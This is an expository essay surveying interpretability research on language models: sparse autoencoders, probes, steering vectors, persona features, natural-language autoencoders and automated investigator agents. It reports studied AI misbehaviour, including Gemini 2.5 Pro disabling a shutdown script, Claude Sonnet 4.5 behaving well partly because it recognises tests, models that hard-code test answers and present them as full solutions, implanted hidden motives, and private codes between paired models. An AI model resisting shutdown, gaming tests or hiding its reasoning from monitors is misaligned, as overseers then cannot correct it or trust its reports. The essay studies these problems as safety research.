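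The premise about unusual cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, so an explanation short enough to use tends to omit those situations, which are often the risky ones. For example, the summary of how Haiku adds two numbers predicted one altered answer correctly and another incorrectly, and dictionaries easily miss rarely active features.

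Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the field's record:

- **Saliency maps** highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.
- **A neuron in BERT**, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. In 2021 researchers reported that the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text.
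- **Chinchilla**, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, took researchers months of work to analyse on a single task. The components they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

These failures are real, but they don't all count against the same project. Saliency maps weren't meant to explain a network's parts, and if networks use superposition, we should expect single neurons to be hard to interpret. The Chinchilla study is the most relevant, and it shows that explaining a network's parts was slow and incomplete work in 2023. We can't tell from this record whether the project is hopeless or unfinished.

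Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, a top-down method. Researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a high-level property, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and others have used the method to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and less able to use dangerous knowledge. Kästner and Crook count this as mechanistic interpretability because they allow a component to be spread across a network. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call the work.

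The top-down approach doesn't solve the problem of unusual cases, though. A single direction for honesty compresses the model far more than a dictionary does, so it should leave out even more exceptions. Olah also defends starting with small parts because people who begin with a plausible theory about a network can easily find misleading support for it.

### Systems that have to be run

A separate argument is that looking inside a model may not help anyone predict it. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between. Other systems may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no such shortcut exists and the only way to learn what they will do is to let them run. Some ecologists think ecosystems have this property.

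If an advanced AI system in a complicated environment is also irreducible, the quickest way to predict its behaviour is to run it in that environment. Knowing its features in detail would then offer no improvement over testing. People could still make coarse predictions, just as ecologists can forecast the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. On this view, safety plans should rely on simple measures such as limiting the actions an AI system can take.

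The comparison with ecosystems is again an analogy. Some networks do have shortcuts. The proofs about the largest of four numbers established a model's accuracy without running every list, and ARC's method for wide random networks beat sampling. But those networks were either tiny or untrained, and running a language model may well be the quickest way to find out exactly which words it will write.

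But people rarely need to know the exact words a model will produce. Gao and colleagues had to understand only one circuit to predict that their network would close too few brackets after a very long list. Running the model is also a poor option when the situation people worry about is too dangerous to stage. Kästner and Crook accept that nobody can predict all the effects of releasing a model into society, but they expect knowledge of its organisation to help people intervene when something goes wrong.

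### Structure above the level of features

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts replies to pessimists that networks are closed systems that people built. Kästner and Crook list the advantages of studying networks rather than brains: researchers know a network's design and all its weights, can perform any experiment and observe all its internal effects, and can choose to build networks that are easier to study.

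That is a good answer to the claim that networks are hidden from us, but Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is about complexity. The otherwise optimistic *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also says that the central difficulty is complexity, not opacity. ARC's 432-parameter network supports this view, since anyone can inspect all of it but nobody can fully explain it.

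Kästner and Crook agree that separate findings about a network don't add up to an understanding of the whole. Their answer is to study how the components are organised and work together, much as biologists do with organs and cells. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and leads us to expect it with other labels. A method that highlights the label as important doesn't explain the mistake.

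Researchers learned this without explaining every neuron in CLIP. Kästner and Crook consider decomposability a matter of degree, and they expect recurring patterns to make networks much simpler in practice than one would guess from their parameter counts. Researchers can find out how much simpler a particular network is only by trying to decompose it.

Olah hopes that features are organised into larger structures, so that people could read a network at a coarser level and look at individual features only when necessary. The best evidence comes from image networks. When these networks are built with separate branches, neurons with similar functions tend to gather in the same branch. A small experiment found traces of the same organisation in the weights of networks without branches. The pattern breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition, which Olah also blames for the shortage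 of similar findings in language models.

Olah's examples in language models include the neurons for a given word in a given language and induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Mrs Okafor" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely the next time the model reads "Mrs". These heads can cause a visible bump in a model's training loss curve, so a small mechanism accounts for something researchers can measure in the model as a whole. The 73 clusters of features in the small story-writing model may be another example.

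Olah asks whether networks might have something like a heart or a respiratory system. A family of word neurons and one kind of attention head fall far short of that. They show that language models have some structure above the level of single features, but not that there is enough of it to make a model readable.

Simon and colleagues look for simplicity elsewhere, in general laws of how networks learn. They call this prospective theory learning mechanics and expect it to describe averages and other coarse statistics, as physics describes a gas without tracking each molecule. One existing rule concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used per step. If both double and the number of steps halves, training often follows nearly the same course:

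| | Learning rate | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.1 | 256 | 10,000 | 2.56 million |
| Second run | 0.2 | 512 | 5,000 | 2.56 million |

Laws like this are evidence that a very complex system can behave simply in some respects. They don't make any particular model legible, since the rule in the table doesn't describe what either run learned. Like bounds on average performance, they could also hold in a model with a hidden backdoor. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and hope the theory will be used to test assumptions interpretability researchers rely on, such as the idea that features are directions.

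### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Partial explanations may still be useful even if nobody can read a whole network, and their usefulness is easier to test. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results of such a test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a real step towards understanding models, their features should already help with some task that people care about for other reasons.

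They chose the task of detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, additions meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, using the activity of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new innocent requests.

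The rival method was a linear probe, a linear model like the hospital's but with the numbers in a layer's activity as its inputs. A probe can use every number in the layer, including ones that correlate with harmful prompts only in the training examples. Smith and colleagues expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to avoid these chance correlations and do better on unfamiliar prompts. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

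| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Single feature | could not fit even the training examples | below the probe, though sometimes close |
| About 20 features | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe on the activity rebuilt by the autoencoder | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |

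The last row shows that the autoencoder lost some of the relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe misranked about one pair in 20 when it used the rebuilt activity, compared with one in 1,000 when it used the original. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap between the features and the probe.

It is less clear why the features did worse. The dictionary may have missed part of the concept, or harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even a perfect dictionary should have beaten the probe. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how useful current dictionaries are than about whether their features are real. A probe also explains little, because it scores each prompt without showing what the score depends on.

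The features did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could have done well by looking at punctuation. The researchers corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found features helpful for spotting flaws in data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

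Because of these and other disappointing results, Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not abandon them. The dictionaries still look incomplete in later work. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data in which they knew all the true features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

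### Understanding for a particular purpose

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and others on the DeepMind team gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. They now recommend choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved well partly for that reason. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic therefore weakened its recognition of tests with a steering vector. To make one, researchers subtract the model's activity on one set of prompts from its activity on a contrasting set:

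*v* = average activity on test-like prompts − average activity on ordinary prompts

new activity = *a* − *c* · *v*

Here *a* is the model's activity on a new prompt and *c* sets the strength of the change. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on test-like prompts and (1, 2) on ordinary ones. The vector would be (4, 0), and subtracting half of it would lower the first number by 2 and leave the second unchanged.

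Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time when its awareness of tests was weakened. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple difference, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions. The vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour observed. Nanda's team doubts this but thinks it is worth checking.

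The team sometimes studies a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

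Nanda's team suspects that networks contain clear structure that drives most of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Interpretability researchers have succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the tail. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably agree with that description. Nanda's team thinks the clear structure is useful enough to study by itself. Gao, who defends the goal of full understanding, worries about what partial methods would miss in future systems.

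One critic of the new approach objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Newton could hardly have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It advises those who do to check every few weeks whether their ideas predict anything.

### A feature that explained a change in GPT-4o

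Even Potts, who defends the field, wrote in August 2025 that he had no safety success story to point to. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part.

Research done two months earlier on the same model makes a better case for features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it malicious in general. For instance, after they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money, though car maintenance has no obvious connection to crime.

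Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity. They then narrowed the features down in three steps:

1. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the bad training, on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misbehaviour, and kept about 1,000 features that had become more active.
2. They added each of these features to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misbehaviour.
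3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, limiting the strength of each so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

The researchers studied what the ten features meant only afterwards, by reading the texts that activated them, with help from a language model. The most powerful feature represented what they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes served as a warning before their ordinary tests found any misbehaviour.

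This suggests that bad advice strengthens a malicious character the model had already learned to represent, an explanation that the training data alone would not suggest. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, including ones for deception and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature led to misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening one could return a misaligned model almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

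A computer narrowed the list from 2.1 million to ten, so nobody had to spend years reading every label. That answers part of the objection from complexity, because people can use a huge dictionary without grasping it as a whole. However, Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had versions of the model from before and after it appeared. An investigator who suspects that a model is hiding something may not know what to look for or have an earlier version to compare.

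### Looking for behaviour nobody has described

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested that harder situation. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour in each run. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of the runs.

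The most successful tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the models under study. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall. Simple activation differences didn't always help either. A steering vector meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because they produced false confessions, which led the agent to investigate faults that didn't exist.

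Features did help with some models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs without extra tools and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had listed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

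These results come mainly from one base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviours by narrow training, so natural ones may be harder to find. They also expect better agents to get more out of the tools. But in one case the agent missed a behaviour despite having a relevant label. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers and presenting the result as a full solution. The autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a direct clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating.

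## Letting machines read the decomposition

People could have an AI system read the 30 million labels, which are too many for any person to read, and ask it questions about the network. The system might do one of three jobs. A labeller describes one part at a time, as language models already do for features. A predictor uses an explanation of a model to predict what the model will do with a new input. An investigator takes a question, such as why a model refused a request, chooses which parts to examine and writes a report.

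A labeller doesn't solve the problem of size, because a person still has to read everything it writes. Predictors and investigators might.

### Simulation by a machine

Using predictors suggests a relaxed version of Lipton's strict standard, in which a model is simulatable if a machine can work through it. Every neural network meets this standard if it is taken literally, because a computer already steps through all of the network's calculations.

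Lipton's standard is meaningful because human ability is limited and hardly changes. Computers keep getting faster, so a network might fail a standard based on what machines can do one year and pass it the next, even though nobody had learned anything more about it.

The relaxed standard becomes more useful if the machine sees only the explanation, not the weights. Successful predictions would then show that the explanation contains enough information to work out what the model does. Some researchers now use "simulatability" in roughly this sense, to mean how much an explanation helps a person or machine predict a model's outputs. This usage doesn't require a human predictor, who was central to Lipton's definition. Successful predictions also test the explanation only if the predictor couldn't have made them without it.

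### Predictors that hardly need the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined that condition in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as professions or emotions. The language models received a description of the task, sometimes with examples of the classifier's answers and explanations of them. The explanations were concepts found inside the classifier, lists of influential words or written justifications.

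The classifier was wrong on half the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the names of the categories. Even if a predictor matched all the classifier's correct answers, it would also have to match a share *e* of the wrong ones:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *e* = 0.7, so *e* = 0.4

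The predictors thus reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, perhaps because the same texts mislead both.

Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four predictors, but their content seemed to matter little. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs against being a dentist. Predictors averaged 0.712 with either method.

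Earlier researchers had tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so predictors had to learn what each label meant. Poché and colleagues tested that fix with a deliberately useless explanation that only named the category the classifier chose. It scored higher than every real concept-based explanation because it revealed to the predictor that, say, Class_0 meant "surgeon".

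They recommend including a useless explanation like this in every such test, as a baseline that real ones must beat. They also recommend testing with more texts the classifier gets wrong, several predictors, and unfamiliar or difficult tasks. Explanations helped most when the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The results don't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations. The largest predictor also had fewer than 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering.

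### Predicting the effect of a change

A more capable predictor did no better with interpretability tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 answers, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30.

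The predictor always saw the original conversation. In some runs it could also look up labelled features from a sparse autoencoder, or query one of two kinds of language model trained to describe activity in words. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, these tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from no effect. They did change individual predictions, but the improvements were offset by cases where a tool missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

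The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but didn't connect them. One kind of description included the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This counts against using a list of active features as an explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test attribution graphs, which are meant to show the connections that a list leaves out. They also didn't let the predictor experiment on the model, since an experiment could have revealed the answer.

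### Agents that run their own experiments

Investigators don't have that restriction. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that explains the components of a circuit. The researchers tell it which components belong to the circuit, and it then forms hypotheses, designs experiments and revises its ideas, using about 14 tool calls per component.

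On six published circuit analyses, the system's explanations often matched those of human experts, but a simpler system that read a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well. Matching the experts was also a poor test, because Opus 4.1 could recite much of the published account of how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, including the locations of individual attention heads. Its explanations became much worse when the researchers mixed enough noise into the experimental results, so it was relying at least partly on those results.

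The experts' account could also be doubtful. They had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts.

### Describing activity in words

Other systems skip the dictionary of features altogether. Anthropic's researchers describe one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It consists of two language models. A verbaliser turns a layer's activity, *h*, into a text, *z*, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activity from the text alone. Training minimises the error:

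error = ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

For three Claude models, the reconstructed activity *R*(*z*) captured 60–80% of the variance. Both parts start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the text readable.

When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the words "grab it", the description of its activity at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activity and added the difference to Opus's own activity. About half the time, Opus then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. This part of the description therefore corresponded to something Opus was using.

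The same description also mentioned painting in a white jacket, which had nothing to do with the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. They had another language model use the descriptions to pick the true continuation of the original text from ten candidates. They also counted the claims that the original text contradicted or didn't support.

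| Model described | True continuation picked | Claims contradicted or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column may overstate the errors, because a correct statement about what the model plans to write could count as unsupported. But some of the errors are clear. One description produced the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell from a sentence that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

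Training rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, so a description can be useful to it and still be mostly false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies a state, not that it explains what the state does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system whose descriptions picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Its developer took this mainly as a sign that the system could convert activity to text and back, not that the descriptions were good.

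The two models might even develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that they consistently did so in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. The descriptions contained false statements that the reconstruction depended on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their own systems, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely harmed the reconstruction. That test can catch a code that depends on exact wording, but a false statement keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated, so it could still carry the same signal.

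Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They proposed changing what training rewards. Suppose the activity points left, right, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess and gets no reward under the original method. In the new method, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activity and has to remove the noise, which the description "horizontal" makes easier. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but didn't eliminate them.

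Activation oracles, another type of system, answer specific questions about a network's activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers suspect that a question makes fabrications harder to spot because the oracle can build a plausible story around it.

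Still, descriptions of activity can help an investigator. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. They report that, without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12–15% of runs with the descriptions and in under 3% without them. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The best current evidence for machine investigators thus comes partly from a tool that doesn't decompose the network.

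### What a person can check

A person who relies on a machine's report can check some of its statements directly. Claims about the input text are the easiest to check because the text is available, so the invented details about white jackets and singers' names are embarrassing but not very dangerous.

Experiments can test claims about what a part does. When a report assigns the same function to several attention heads, Haklay and colleagues propose swapping the heads' weights to see whether the model's behaviour changes. By this measure, the experts' groups of heads were more coherent on average than the agent's, which were more coherent than random groups.

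The decomposition can also be used to check the machine. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activity suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. This was supported by an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem.

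Claims about what a model believes are harder to verify. Descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding, though it never said so. Nobody can look up what Opus really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check that the figure moved in the expected direction, for example when they made tests more realistic. They conclude that the measure can be used to compare situations, but not to determine how strongly Opus believes it is in a test.

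Spot checks can't reveal what a report leaves out. Every sentence might be correct even if the report omits the most important mechanism, and to find the omission, someone would have to search the material that the machine was supposed to read. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a model's explanation of itself can't establish that it has no deceptive reasoning or hidden objective.

Their November 2026 survey proposes five layers of safeguards for automated interpretability in general. In the first, human experts review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones automated checks have flagged. Reviewing 5% of 30 million labels would take one person more than 12 working years at a minute per label. A much smaller sample is enough to estimate the average quality. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of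 the time. But 300,000 labels would then be wrong, and even the 5% sample would miss any particular one of them 95% of the time.

The next check is to generate explanations repeatedly with different language models and review those that disagree or fail experiments. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because models can share biases. Three of the predictors that Poché and colleagues tested agreed on about 85% of their predictions, even though the explanations had little effect on those predictions.

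Barez and colleagues also want auditors to plant misleading features and see whether they fool the system. The system should state its confidence, and researchers should measure its error rate on parts whose function they already know. Few parts have known functions, though, and Haklay and colleagues found that a language model may have memorised the published answers. Finally, regulators should treat unchecked explanations as hypotheses and repeat the analysis whenever the model or the system changes.

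### Whether this only moves the opacity

One argument for having machines read the decomposition is the amount of material. Barez and colleagues think comprehensive oversight of models with billions of parameters requires analysis that takes little human labour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say other language models can easily search and summarise descriptions in ordinary words.

People may have to let machines read the decomposition because there is so much of it. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so a 1,000-token conversation would produce about half a million. In the search for Haiku's hidden motive, a verbaliser described the activity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated, and Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two researchers had first checked Opus's judgement on 22 reports. Someone who reads only the final success rate is relying on three networks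 that nobody can simulate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser is itself a black box. Nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a particular statement, and the verbaliser might add inferences of its own. A sparse autoencoder does a much simpler calculation, so it is less able to add anything that isn't in the activity.

Using a separate, trusted model as the reader may reduce accuracy. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to describe its own features described them better than a 70-billion-parameter one did. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when models predicted their own behaviour, so the advantage may hold only for some tasks. Where it does hold, the best reader of a suspect model would be a copy of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that a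 copy trained to describe internal activity would report honestly even if the original wouldn't. They also note that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe it.

People don't have to understand how a machine found something if they can test what it found. A truffle hunter doesn't know how the dog's nose works, but can dig where the dog stops and see whether there is a truffle. Where the dog doesn't stop, the hunter can only trust that there isn't one.
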